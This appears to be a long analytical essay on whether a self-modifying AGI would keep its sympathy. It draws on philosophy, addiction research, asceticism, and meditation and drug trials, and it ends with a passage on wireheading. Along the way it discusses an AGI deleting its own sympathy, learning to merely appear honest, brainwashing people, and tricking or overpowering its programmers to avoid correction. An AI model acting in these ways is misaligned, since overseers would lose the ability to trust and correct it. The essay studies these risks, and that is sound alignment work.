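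This seems right about the mother but is less comforting about Huck, whose considered judgment was that he ought to turn Jim in. Watson allows that people can absorb attitudes from their upbringing that they don't really value. For example, someone may still feel that divorce is wicked after he has stopped seeing any reason to think so. But Huck still saw reason to think that helping Jim was wrong, so on Watson's account his sympathy would probably be the alien motive.

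Watson also notices that people value some of their appetites. Most of us would feel we had lost something if we never got hungry again and lived on tasteless capsules. A mind could value sympathy in the same way. It would then refuse an edit that left it helping people efficiently but feeling nothing for them, even if they were no worse off.

Byrnes has a less flattering theory of where second-order desires come from. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he starts with an agent that has no Approval Reward. If this agent wants something, it also wants to keep wanting it, because of ordinary goal preservation.

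Byrnes thinks humans' second-order desires come mostly from Approval Reward, as with the man who is ashamed of staying in bed with a novel. Approval Reward gives people no particular reason to keep their current desires, because the people they admire might well admire change. It also lets them use reflection to outmaneuver the urges they are ashamed of.

Byrnes concludes that an AGI with Approval Reward would change upon reflection as much as humans do, and maybe more, since it would have more ways to modify itself. An AGI without it should mostly get better at pursuing what it already wanted. This is awkward for his proposal to use Approval Reward to keep an AGI decent, because it is also the drive most likely to make the AGI want to rewrite itself. If his theory is right, Watson's suspicion was also correct, since the addict's condemnation of the craving comes from another innate drive.

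### Ainslie's bargaining selves

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who has studied addiction since the 1970s, describes the self in *Breakdown of Will* (2001) as a population of interests with no inner authority over them. Each interest forms around a reward and lasts as long as it keeps obtaining that reward. Different interests dominate at different times, so a smoker may resolve at night to quit and then smoke in the morning without having learned anything new or been persuaded otherwise.

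Ainslie explains the reversal by the way people discount delayed rewards. In experiments, people and animals often behave as though a reward's present value were

V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. This is *hyperbolic discounting*. Suppose that k is 1 per day, and someone can have either a reward of 50 or a reward of 100 that comes three days later:

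| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50/11 ≈ 4.5 | 100/14 ≈ 7.1 | Larger reward |
| 2 | 50/3 ≈ 16.7 | 100/6 ≈ 16.7 | None |
| 0 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 | Smaller reward |

Ten days ahead, she prefers to wait for the larger reward. Her preference reverses two days before the smaller reward arrives, and when the smaller reward is available, it seems twice as good as the larger one.

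Economists more often assume exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each day of delay. If that fraction is 10 percent, the rewards are worth about 17.4 and 25.4 ten days before the smaller one is available, and 50 and 72.9 when it is available. The larger reward is always worth about 1.46 times as much as the smaller one, so her preference never reverses.

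A k of 1 per day is much steeper than adults usually show when choosing between sums of money. Kris Kirby and colleagues reported in 1999 that heroin addicts discounted delayed money about twice as steeply as other people, though this can't show whether impatience leads to addiction or the other way around. Preferences can also reverse for reasons other than discounting. For example, the smell of coffee can make someone want a cigarette even though the wait for one hasn't changed.

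A person who foresees the reversal can act before it happens. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, some pigeons learned to peck a key whose only effect was to prevent a later offer of a small, immediate amount of food. They then got a larger amount after a short wait. People who want to quit smoking give their cigarettes away for much the same reason.

They can also bargain with themselves. Suppose the woman faces the same choice every day, and she expects that whatever she does today she will also do on the next 14 days. Giving in on all 15 days is worth 50 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/15), or about 165.9. Waiting on all 15 days is worth 100 × (1/4 + 1/5 + … + 1/18), or about 166.2. Waiting is worth slightly more, even though the smaller reward is available immediately. If she were choosing for only 14 days in total, she would give in.

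Ainslie thinks willpower mostly consists of treating today's choice as a precedent in this way. Only the person herself enforces the bargain, through her expectations, so it can fail if she thinks today is an exception. People who are afraid of making exceptions may become too rigid, as some dieters do.

Byrnes's explanation of patience differs from Ainslie's but is compatible with it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says that someone saving for a car usually already enjoys doing so, because she is proud of her plan and tells her friends about it. If the woman in the example immediately got 30 units of pride from waiting, waiting would be worth 55 in all, and she would not need to think about precedents. But she would then be patient only as long as she admired patience.

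### When the editing tool is available

When people's preferences reverse, they usually reverse again. A smoker who lights up in the morning will probably want to quit again by evening. If she could edit her desires, she might make permanent whichever preference she had at the time.

An AGI that discounts as steeply as the woman in the example could become reliably kind or permanently indifferent, depending on the day it gained access to its own code. It might have to choose between a reward of 50 for shutting a suffering person out of its thoughts and a reward of 100, three days later, for helping him properly. Ten days in advance, it would prefer to help, so it would see its wish to look away as a temptation and delete it. With the man in front of it, it would prefer the immediate relief and might delete its sympathy instead.

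Watson describes a related danger. Some desires make a person sincerely think their object is worthwhile, but only while the desire lasts. Afterward he regrets having been swayed and decides to be on his guard. An AGI that edited itself in such a state might never regret it, since the edit could remove whatever would have made it object.

One precaution would be a waiting period, such as requiring the AGI to approve an edit on ten separate days before making it. Programmers could also give it exponential discounting. Both would help with impulses that fade, but calm reflection doesn't always lead to compassion. Huck decided to turn Jim in before he set off in the canoe, and he changed his mind only when Jim called after him. With a waiting period, he might have deleted his sympathy after a week of calmly considering his duty to Jim's owner. It would be safer to make the AGI consider the edit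 both when it was calm and when it was with the people the edit would affect.

### The Russian nobleman

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self".

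By middle age he has changed, and he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit suggests that she might reasonably feel she can't. She made the promise to the young man, and in her eyes the middle-aged man isn't the person who can release her from it.

Most readers probably sympathize with the young nobleman because he is generous. If a young fanatic had signed away the land to pay for a pogrom, we would hope that his older self found a way out. The nobleman also can't know whether his older self will disagree with him because he has grown selfish or because he has learned something, such as that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. In his document, he treats both kinds of change as corruption.

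In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls the corresponding problem for AGI the value drift dilemma. If programmers don't lock in some present values, such as the view that torture is bad, they can't predict what an AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do, they rule out moral growth and the result is brittle. He finds both options intuitively unacceptable but leans toward not locking values in, partly because humanity has always lived without locked-in values.

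An AGI might still choose to bind its future self, as the nobleman did. A commenter on Byrnes's post favors an AGI that predicts where a whole series of changes to itself would lead and judges the result by its present values, so it would reject a series that ended in torture. This is less rigid than the nobleman's document, since the AGI could accept changes it didn't expect to end badly.

The nobleman in Parfit's story also needed his wife, because he couldn't trust himself to keep his own rule and so handed the power to change it to her. An AGI could similarly ask its programmers to control any changes to its drives. But the nobleman can only plead with his wife, while a superintelligence that changed its mind might be able to trick or overpower its programmers.

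### Whether pride could hold out against a desire for outcomes

An AGI with Byrnes's two drives would be divided between wanting people to feel good and taking pride in acting honestly and respecting their wishes. In a dialogue from *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, his pessimist fears that the desire for people to feel good would gradually shift social norms toward promoting bliss. His optimist replies that an AGI with foresight would notice this and object.

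The pessimist thinks respect for what people want is a weak defense, because the AGI can influence what people want. He adds that the process needn't be conscious, since human culture has drifted for centuries with barely any forethought. The optimist points out that nobody was in charge of human culture, whereas a single dominant superintelligence could plan ahead.

The pessimist's next point is probably the best in the exchange. Pride in one's virtues was supposed to be safe because it concerns how one acts now and doesn't aim at a future state of the world. The optimist now wants that pride to make one look far ahead and steer events, which seems inconsistent with the reason it was supposed to be safe.

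The problem is worse for an AGI that can edit itself. Refusing to lie doesn't by itself give someone a reason to keep herself from becoming a liar next year, just as Carlsmith's honest person won't tell one lie today to prevent five tomorrow. But wanting a particular outcome does give her a reason to protect that desire and remove whatever gets in its way. So pride would have to include some concern for the future to compete with such desires, but an AGI that wanted the future to be full of virtue might start steering people toward it.

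The optimist answers that one can take pride in the story of one's whole life and in "what sort of force you are in the world". He says an AGI could find it appealing both to cooperate with people now and to have led them toward a good future. The pessimist grants that this sounds nice, but says the two must sometimes conflict, and he sees no reason to expect the AGI to care enough about the later parts of its story when something in the present tempts it to act otherwise. The optimist admits that he has shown only that the plan might work.

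He also argues that there should be a range of strengths, between negligible and overwhelming, at which the Sympathy Reward matters without overriding the AGI's other motives.

The argument weakens once the AGI can change its own settings. A pencil can lean left or right, and at some point in between it balances on its tip, but it won't stay there. A balance between sympathy and pride would be just as hard to maintain if the AGI used any slight advantage of sympathy to strengthen its sympathy further. The optimist needs a balance that the AGI would return to after a disturbance, for example because it was proud of being balanced.

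Finally, the optimist points out that humans have both drives, and normal people don't force others into experience machines. The pessimist suspects that humanity may eventually do so. The optimist replies that even if the pessimist is right about uncoordinated human culture, an AGI with foresight could do better.

Byrnes tentatively concludes that the problem isn't hopeless in principle but could well occur in practice. That seems fair, but the dialogue mostly concerns how an AGI with fixed drives would behave, and hardly covers an AGI that could adjust the balance among its own drives.

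Much would also depend on what the AGI was proud of. Byrnes's pessimist points out that a desire for admiration can become a desire for an outcome, which a superintelligence could satisfy by brainwashing people into adoring it. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and a superintelligence could not brainwash a cartoon character.

Byrnes therefore distinguishes two ways of acquiring a source of pride. A man might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine and so comes to admire others who love it. Byrnes thinks that an AGI that learned honesty in the first way would probably learn to appear honest, since that is what people visibly reward. He has more hope for an AGI that comes to take pride in honesty because it hates being confused and delights in understanding things. If such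 an AGI could edit itself, it would have a reason to protect its honesty even when nobody could catch it lying.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on how AIs would settle inner conflicts

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider the hope that a smart enough AI would notice its inner conflicts, see what its makers had intended, and repair itself accordingly. They reply with a version of the goal-preservation argument: an AI would judge any repair by its current preferences, so it would probably keep any alien preferences it had.

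They compare this with people's attitude to evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes, but people who learn this don't start spending all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics. They would rather love a few children. When people tone down the parts of themselves they find ugly, they judge by their own sense of what is ugly, and an AI changing itself would judge by its own sense too.

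An AI would still correct some faults, such as a tendency to make wrong predictions about biology experiments, because accurate predictions make almost any goal easier to achieve. But it would find nothing to fix in a desire to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI might remove good impulses that its makers had managed to instill. Their main example is curiosity. An AI with a crude urge to explore might realize that it could instead calculate the value of each piece of information, and delete the urge. Humans would mostly refuse to do this because they have become fond of curiosity for its own sake, but an AI might not have the emotional makeup to do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares expect kindness to be at risk as well.

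The comparison with curiosity is only partly convincing. Curiosity is useful for almost any goal, so an AI with other goals can find a better substitute for it. Kindness has a substitute only if the AI values it as a means to something else, such as getting others to cooperate. An AI that was kind for that reason might well stop being kind once it no longer needed cooperation. But if it wanted people to do well for their own sake, a more efficient way of getting cooperation would not replace that desire. The feeling of sympathy is more likely to be removed, since an AI might regard it as a crude signal and prefer to calculate people's welfare directly.

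Byrnes's proposal would supply some of the emotional makeup that Yudkowsky and Soares say is missing, because an AGI with Approval Reward could become fond of its own kindness, unless it came to admire detachment instead.

### How the conflict could end

One drive might lead an AGI to remove all the others, and the result would be stable because no motive would be left to oppose it. A desire for outcomes has an advantage, because it always gives the AGI some reason to remove scruples that get in the way. If pride remained instead, the AGI might care a great deal about being honest but no longer mind whether people suffered, so it might be scrupulous but do little to help them.

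A lasting compromise is also possible. An AGI might sometimes be mostly sympathetic, wanting everyone to be as happy as possible, and at other times mostly principled, wanting to respect people's choices. In either mood, it gives a score of 100 to a future where that mood's aim is fully achieved at the expense of the other, and 0 to the reverse. It gives 70 to a compromise where it keeps both drives and makes people happier only with their consent.

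If the AGI is equally likely to be in either mood when the editing tool becomes available, leaving the matter to chance is worth 50 in both moods, so it would prefer the compromise in both. If it is sympathetic 80 percent of the time, leaving the matter to chance is worth 80 in its sympathetic mood, so it would refuse the compromise in that mood. Once it has the tool, it can get 100 in either mood by editing immediately, so the compromise will last only if the AGI binds itself beforehand, as the nobleman did.

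An even balance between drives therefore gives the AGI a reason to compromise, even though such a balance sounds unstable. But the AGI makes this compromise between its own moods, and the people affected have no say in it. It might decide to persuade people to choose bliss and then respect their choice.

The result could also depend on accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their personal philosophy to a particular thought they had at age five, six or seven. They tend to say that if something had prevented the thought on Tuesday, it might not have come to them on Thursday, or might not have mattered as much. Yudkowsky and Soares expect small twists in an AI's early thoughts to have similarly large effects once it can modify itself. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes likewise names path-dependence as one of the main dangers if an AGI's desires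 stop updating in response to new rewards.

Before relying on an AGI, programmers could test for this by running several copies that differed only in when they gained access to their own drives, or in which conflict they met first, and checking whether the copies ended up wanting the same things. If some became kind and others indifferent, the kindness of any one of them would be largely luck. If they all became kind, that would be better evidence, provided none had realized what the programmers hoped to see.

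## Meditation, ascetic practice and drugs that change desire

People already change their own desires, with much cruder tools than an AGI would have. Monks have fasted to rid themselves of lust, and millions of people take drugs that change what they want or feel. Most of them want to change one troublesome desire and would be dismayed if they also came to care less about other people.

### The Desert Fathers and the Skoptsy

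In the fourth century, thousands of Christians moved to the Egyptian desert to live as hermits or in loose communities. Evagrius of Pontus, the most systematic writer among these Desert Fathers, aimed at *apatheia*, or freedom from the passions. He listed eight kinds of tempting thought, including gluttony, lust, anger and pride, and prescribed remedies for them in his *Praktikos*. He wrote that hunger, hard work and solitude weaken desire, and that singing psalms, patience and giving to the poor calm anger.

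Evagrius intended love to survive apatheia, the freedom from passions. He called love the offspring of apatheia, and seems to have thought that anger and greed kept people from loving each other. Jerome objected that a person without passions would have to be either a stone or God.

The monks' own stories suggest that some attachments faded and others grew. Abba Agathon, on a trip to town, found a sick stranger in the street. He rented a room, worked to pay for it and nursed the man for four months. But when Abba Poemen's mother came to see her sons, they shut the door on her, and Poemen told her through it that she would see them in the next life if she gave them up in this one. Singer might admire Agathon's care for a stranger, but few readers will admire how Poemen treated his mother. Admirers collected these stories to instruct other monks, so we hear little about any who simply became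 cold.

Maintaining the effects took constant effort. Palladius, who knew Evagrius, reports that Evagrius once stood naked in a well through a winter night to fight lust. Evagrius had lived in the desert for about sixteen years when he died, and he said near the end that he had been free of lust for only the last three.

The Skoptsy, a Russian sect that the authorities discovered in 1772, tried to end lust permanently through surgery. They believed that lust was the root of sin and that castration could restore the purity people had before the Fall. Men had their testicles removed and sometimes the penis as well, and some women had their nipples or breasts cut off. Castration greatly reduces most men's sex drive, though not every man's. The women's operations left the ovaries in place and probably reduced desire much less.

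The Skoptsy didn't set out to remove charity either. They called one another brother and sister and helped fellow members with money and work. Outsiders accused them of exchanging lust for greed, since many were successful traders and money changers. But people say similar things about other trading minorities, so the accusation is poor evidence that the Skoptsy's character changed.

A disillusioned Skopets could not undo his castration, whereas a monk who lost his conviction could leave the desert and recover his appetites. Some of those castrated were children, who had no settled view of their desires. The adults around them imposed their own convictions on them, much as Parfit's nobleman tried to impose his on an older self who might disagree.

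### Training empathy and training compassion

In meditation experiments, researchers can measure people before and after training, which nobody did for the monks. In 2014 Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues reported a test of whether training affects sharing others' pain differently from feeling concern for them. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* describes the design. Twenty-five women who had never meditated took a six-hour course in empathy, followed later by a six-hour course in compassion, and practiced at home. Another 28 women took two matching courses in memory.

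After the empathy course, the women felt more empathy and more negative emotion when they watched videos of other people. After the compassion course, they felt more positive emotion, and the increase in negative emotion shrank. The two courses also changed activity in different parts of the brain.

This result is encouraging for Byrnes's account. Compassion training seems to make looking at suffering hurt less, which would weaken the motive to look away. An AGI might similarly reduce the pain of sympathy without reducing the concern. But the pain is also part of why people help, so feeling better while watching someone suffer isn't obviously progress. In a related experiment, Susanne Leiberg and colleagues gave 27 women a day of compassion training and 32 women a day of memory training. The compassion group then helped strangers more in a computer game, so the warm feeling didn't replace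 helping, at least in that setting.

Neither experiment assigned people to groups at random. In Klimecki's, everyone took the empathy course first, so the experiment can't show what the compassion course would have done by itself. The amount women practiced at home was unrelated to any of the results, which is surprising if practice caused the changes.

The ReSource Project, which Singer also led, was more ambitious, with three-month modules on attention, care and compassion, and understanding other people's thoughts. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* explains that each module began with a three-day silent retreat and continued with weekly classes and daily practice through an app. The two main groups took the second and third modules in opposite orders, so each served as a comparison for the other. According to *Differential benefits of mental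 training types*, a further group took only the compassion module, which let the researchers check whether compassion training worked without prior training in attention.

For *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*, Anne Böckler and colleagues used thirteen measures to assess how 332 participants treated others, before nine months of mental training and after each module. *Spreading positive change*, a review, reports that compassion practice increased altruistically motivated behavior, such as giving money away with no prospect of getting any back. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that people can deliberately strengthen their concern for others. However, the participants had volunteered for the training, so they can't have been hostile to becoming kinder.

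### How far to trust the meditation trials

Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, reviewed 22 randomized trials with 1,685 healthy adults and could pool the results of 16. In their table, an effect of 0 means meditation made no difference, and 1 is the maximum. Positive numbers for aggression and prejudice mean people had less of them.

| Outcome | Average effect (*r*) | 95% confidence interval |
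|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 |
| Compassion | 0.37 | 0.24 to 0.49 |
| Connectedness | 0.22 | −0.05 to 0.49 |
| Aggression | 0.11 | −0.17 to 0.48 |
| Prejudice | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.30 |

Only the effects on empathy and compassion were statistically significant. Kreplin and colleagues had little confidence even in those, because they graded 61 percent of the studies as weak and none as strong. Almost half the studies discussed "marginally significant" results, usually without much caution. One paper described a p-value of 0.069 as marginally significant when it favored meditation, and on the next page described the same value as non-significant when that suited its hypothesis.

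Kreplin and colleagues also report that compassion rose only when one of a study's authors had taught the meditation, and only when the comparison group was on a waiting list. Their figures support this only weakly. The average effect on compassion was 0.36 in trials with a waiting list and 0.37 in trials where the comparison group did another activity. The second figure missed significance because it was less precise. The effect was 0.42 when an author taught and 0.26 otherwise, but that difference wasn't significant either. The trials are too poor to show whether the benefit persists when the teacher isn't an author and the comparison group has an activity of its own.

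A more basic problem is that most of the compassion studies used self-compassion, kindness toward oneself, as their main outcome. Someone could improve a lot on that scale without doing anything for anybody else. A more recent app-based trial, *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, measured both and found that compassion for others rose by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations and self-compassion by 0.30 to 0.44.

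Expectations may also explain some of this, since people who sign up for compassion training know what it is supposed to do. Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, addressed this by giving one group a placebo presented as oxytocin, a hormone said to increase compassion. The trial had only 57 participants in three groups, but most earlier research lacked such a comparison.

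### When mindfulness reduces helping

Mindfulness meditation trains people to notice their present experience without judging it. It doesn't involve wishing anyone well, so its effects on kindness are closer to a true side effect. Michael Poulin and colleagues suspected in *Minding Your Own Business?* (2021) that these effects depend on whether people think of themselves mainly as separate individuals or as members of families and groups.

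In one experiment, 366 students at the University at Buffalo spent fifteen minutes either practicing mindfulness by focusing on their breathing or letting their minds wander. They then read about a local charity for poor and homeless people and could stay to stuff envelopes for it. Mindfulness reduced the number of envelopes stuffed by 15 percent among students who saw themselves as independent, but increased it by 17 percent among those who thought of themselves in terms of their relationships and groups.

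Mindfulness did not significantly change how much compassion either kind of student reported. In the Rokia experiment, too, people's feelings may not have matched their actions. Asking people how much they care is evidently a poor way to find out whether an edit has changed what they will do.

The envelope result is also less certain than its tiny p-value suggests. Poulin and colleagues tested the idea on data from an experiment designed for another purpose. Their statistical model assumed that the numbers of envelopes students stuffed would vary only modestly around their averages, but some students stuffed none and one stuffed 158.

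They then ran a second experiment with 325 students. To put the students in one frame of mind or the other, they had them click on the pronouns in a story written with either "I" or "we". The students could then volunteer to chat online with possible donors. University at Buffalo's *Mindfulness can make you selfish* (2021) reports that mindfulness made the "I" group 33 percent less likely to volunteer and the "we" group 40 percent more likely. If a few pronouns can reverse the effect, mindfulness may mostly strengthen whatever aims a person has at the time. It would then be fairly safe for a mind that is already kind, but it wouldn't make an indifferent mind kinder.

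Andrew Hafenbrack, Matthew LaPalme and Isabelle Solal found that meditation can weaken care for others more directly, by reducing guilt. *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (2021) reports eight experiments with more than 1,400 people in the United States and Portugal. In one, people wrote about a time they had wronged someone, and some of them then meditated on their breathing. Everyone then divided an imaginary $100 among a birthday present for the person they had wronged, a charity for flood victims and themselves. According to the Foster School of Business' *Got Guilt?*, the meditators allocated 17 percent less to the present, and reduced guilt explained the difference.

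A technique that quiets unpleasant feelings will also quiet useful ones such as guilt, even though most people who meditate to feel calmer aren't trying to avoid making amends. In Byrnes's terms, guilt is largely the painful side of Approval Reward. An AGI that learned to observe its guilt calmly and let it pass might stop apologizing while keeping all its principles.

The last of the eight experiments compared breathing meditation with loving-kindness meditation, in which people picture others and wish them well. Those who did the loving-kindness meditation were more willing to apologize and make up. The experiment doesn't show that they were more willing than people who hadn't meditated, and it again measured only what people said they would do. Still, it suggests that the content of a practice matters. Hafenbrack told PsyPost (*Mindfulness meditation reduces prosocial reparative behaviors*,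 2022) that many secular versions of mindfulness had toned down or dropped the teaching about treating others well.

### Zen and the Japanese military

Kreplin and colleagues mention a traditional worry about meditation without ethics, which is that a sniper can be perfectly mindful as he pulls the trigger. Brian Victoria, a historian and Zen priest, argued in *Zen at War* (1997) that something like this had happened on a national scale in Japan. He documented how prominent Zen teachers supported the country's wars up to 1945 and recommended Zen as training for soldiers. One of them, Harada Daiun, wrote in 1939 that the highest wisdom was for a soldier to simply march when told to march and simply shoot when told to shoot.

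Victoria also criticized D. T. Suzuki, who popularized Zen in the West. Suzuki wrote that the ideal swordsman wishes nobody any harm and that it is really the sword that does the killing. This fits what Bandura called displacement of responsibility. Zen students give up the sense of a separate self partly to become less selfish, but the same idea can also imply that nobody is to blame for a killing.

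Several Buddhists have disputed Victoria's portrayals of individuals. Kemmyō Taira Satō, a follower of Suzuki, argued in 2008 that Victoria had quoted Suzuki selectively and overlooked his criticisms of militarism. Muhō Nölke, a later abbot of the temple where the Zen teacher Sawaki Kōdō had taught, accused Victoria of taking Sawaki's remarks out of context. Victoria has defended his readings. His general claim about Zen institutions is better supported, and in 2001 Myōshin-ji, a major branch of Rinzai Zen, apologized for supporting the war.

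It is much harder to show that meditation made anyone more willing to kill. Other Buddhist sects and many Japanese Christians supported the war too, and nobody measured whether soldiers who meditated behaved worse than soldiers who didn't. But decades of practice did not stop some highly regarded teachers from endorsing killing.

These teachers already taught ethics, so adding ethics to the mental training wouldn't obviously have helped. They taught loyalty to the emperor, and some reinterpreted the Buddhist precept against killing to permit war. A compassion course in Zurich and a wartime temple in Kyoto both combined mental training with moral instruction, and much of the difference in what they encouraged came from the instruction.

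Detachment removes some motives for violence, such as hatred and fear, but it may also weaken the revulsion that stops some people from killing. Franz K., the policeman who ran into the woods and vomited after shooting three people, stopped because he couldn't stand it. He might have continued if he had been trained to observe his nausea calmly.

### Painkillers and antidepressants

Drugs offer a better test of side effects than meditation does, because a pill contains no moral teaching and a placebo can look exactly like it. In 2016 Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way tested the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) on 80 college students in one experiment and 114 in another. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes how students took either 1,000 milligrams or a placebo and later heard short, loud blasts of noise.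 Those who had taken the drug found the noise less unpleasant, thought it would be less unpleasant for another student, and felt less distress and concern for people who had to hear it.

In *A Social Analgesic?*, Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019) then tested empathy for good experiences. People who had taken the drug felt less pleasure at other people's good news, although they still recognized that it was good. This agrees with the first result, but it isn't independent confirmation because the same researchers ran both studies.

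Markus Rütgen and colleagues found a similar effect in 2015 with a placebo that they described to participants as a strong painkiller. It reduced the participants' own pain and also their empathy for someone else's. Together these findings suggest that people partly use their own pain system to understand pain in others, so dulling it reduces both. The studies measured ratings, so they don't show that people who take painkillers neglect their friends. The effects were also modest, and a dose of acetaminophen wears off within hours.

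An AGI with Sympathy Reward might have a good reason to reduce its own capacity for distress, for example to concentrate better. If its sympathy depended on the same mechanisms, it would lose some sympathy too, and the AGI would sincerely judge that other people were suffering less.

Antidepressants that act on serotonin can have the opposite effect, at least at first. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave 24 healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, a placebo and another drug on separate days. On citalopram, the volunteers were less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, especially when the harm was direct and personal. They were also less likely to punish someone for an unfair offer of money by making him lose his share.

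John Harris and Sarah Chan doubted that making people more averse to harming others was a moral improvement. They asked whether Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered a terrorist on a flight in 2009, would have acted if he had been more averse. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence at that point concerned only hypothetical dilemmas about innocent victims, and that nobody on the plane thought it would be wrong to stop the terrorist, though the other passengers were afraid to.

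Later work used real pain. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, let people earn money by allowing electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. People on a placebo gave up about 35 pence to prevent each shock to themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. On citalopram the figures rose to about 60 and 73. Both rose by around 70 percent, so the drug seems to have made people more averse to pain in general, whoever felt it. (*Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* notes that levodopa, which raises dopamine, made people less altruistic.)

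Antidepressants look less favorable when patients take them for months. In a 2017 survey of 669 people on antidepressants, Guy Goodwin and colleagues found that 46 percent reported some emotional blunting, though depression itself can cause that. Rütgen and colleagues followed 29 depressed patients in 2019 and found that before treatment they responded to other people's pain about as much as healthy people did, but after three months on antidepressants they responded less. The study had no placebo group, so the patients might have changed without the drugs. Still, the effects of one dose don't show what a lasting change would do, and an AGI's edits might last indefinitely.

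### Semaglutide and craving for alcohol

Semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that imitates the gut hormone GLP-1, may be a weak version of the pill that Frankfurt's unwilling addict would have taken. In *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) studied 108 people in Copenhagen who had obesity and wanted help with their drinking. They gave half of them weekly injections of semaglutide for 26 weeks and the other half injections of salt water. Everyone could also have up to ten therapy sessions.

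On a 30-point scale of craving, scores fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with the placebo. The share of days on which people drank heavily fell by 41.1 percentage points with the drug and 26.4 with the placebo. The placebo group therefore improved about two-thirds as much as the semaglutide group, but the drug's additional effect is clinically useful. More than half of those on semaglutide had nausea, compared with 7 percent of those on the placebo, so many people could probably guess which they were getting. A blood marker of recent drinking fell only in the semaglutide group, so it is unlikely that people merely said they drank less.

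Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, ran a smaller trial with 48 people and excluded anyone trying to cut down. These drinkers were closer to Frankfurt's willing addict, or his wanton. Nine weeks of low doses reduced their craving too. They drank less on each drinking day, but drank on about as many days. The drug apparently weakens the craving whether or not the person wants to be rid of it. Kelley (2026), in *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?*, describes a trial of semaglutide tablets with 50 people that also found less day-to-day craving.

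The effect of weight-loss drugs on drinking probably depends on continued treatment. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, point out that no randomized trial has shown that the benefit lasts after people stop taking the drug. They also say that nobody yet knows how much of the benefit comes from changes in the brain's response to reward and how much from nausea, fullness or weight loss.

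None of these trials reported whether participants' concern for other people changed. There is no particular reason to think it fell, and people who drink less may well treat their families better. But semaglutide reduces the appeal of both food and alcohol, so its effect isn't limited to one desire, and researchers would have to measure affection to learn whether the drug dulls that too.

### Which desires people choose to weaken

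People mostly try to weaken desires that hurt them, such as cravings, or that they are ashamed of, such as lust. Hardly anyone in these cases set out to become less compassionate. Poemen came closest when he turned his mother away, but he presumably saw her claim on him as a temptation. This pattern is mildly reassuring about an AGI that has human drives and human reasons for editing them, and it fits Byrnes's view that people protect the motives they are proud of.

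No one knows how often changing people's desires makes them care less about others as a side effect. Most researchers who change desires don't measure this, and those who do usually expect to find an effect. In the studies that measured it, concern or helping fell with acetaminophen and, for some people, with mindfulness, but rose with compassion training. A single dose of citalopram seems to have shifted it in one direction, and months of treatment perhaps in the other. The declines were generally small and temporary, but so were the changes in desire.

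The encouraging results come largely from people who wanted to become kinder and had teachers to show them how. Evagrius's companions already believed in charity when they reached the desert, and the ReSource volunteers gave nine months to their training. *The Role of One's Motive in Meditation Practices and Prosociality* makes a similar point about motive, and Poulin's experiment with pronouns suggests that even a passing motive can matter. An AGI that adjusted its drives to work faster would be more like someone taking a painkiller. It would have no teacher and would not be trying to become kinder.

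Doctors discovered semaglutide's effect on drinking by accident, when patients taking it for other reasons noticed that they no longer wanted alcohol. A slight loss of sympathy might be harder to notice, because the person would also be slightly less interested in the people she was neglecting. An AGI trying to detect such a change would do better to ask those people.

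## Brain-like AGI with access to its own reward circuitry

Semaglutide and painkillers affect the brain's reward system indirectly. An AGI that could edit itself might change the code that computes its reward and set that reward as high as it liked. This would be the most direct form of wireheading. Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, trace the word to a 1969 science-fiction story by Larry Niven, who took the idea from experiments on animals.

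### Rats and patients who could stimulate their own brains

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and let each rat switch on a brief current by pressing a lever. One rat pressed the lever more than 7,500 times in 12 hours, and almost stopped when the current was off. In an experiment that Routtenberg and Lindy published in 1965, rats had only a short time each day to choose between food and stimulation, and some chose stimulation and starved. But in 1964, when Valenstein and Beer gave rats food and a working lever around the clock, the rats pressed the lever a great deal and still ate, groomed and slept.

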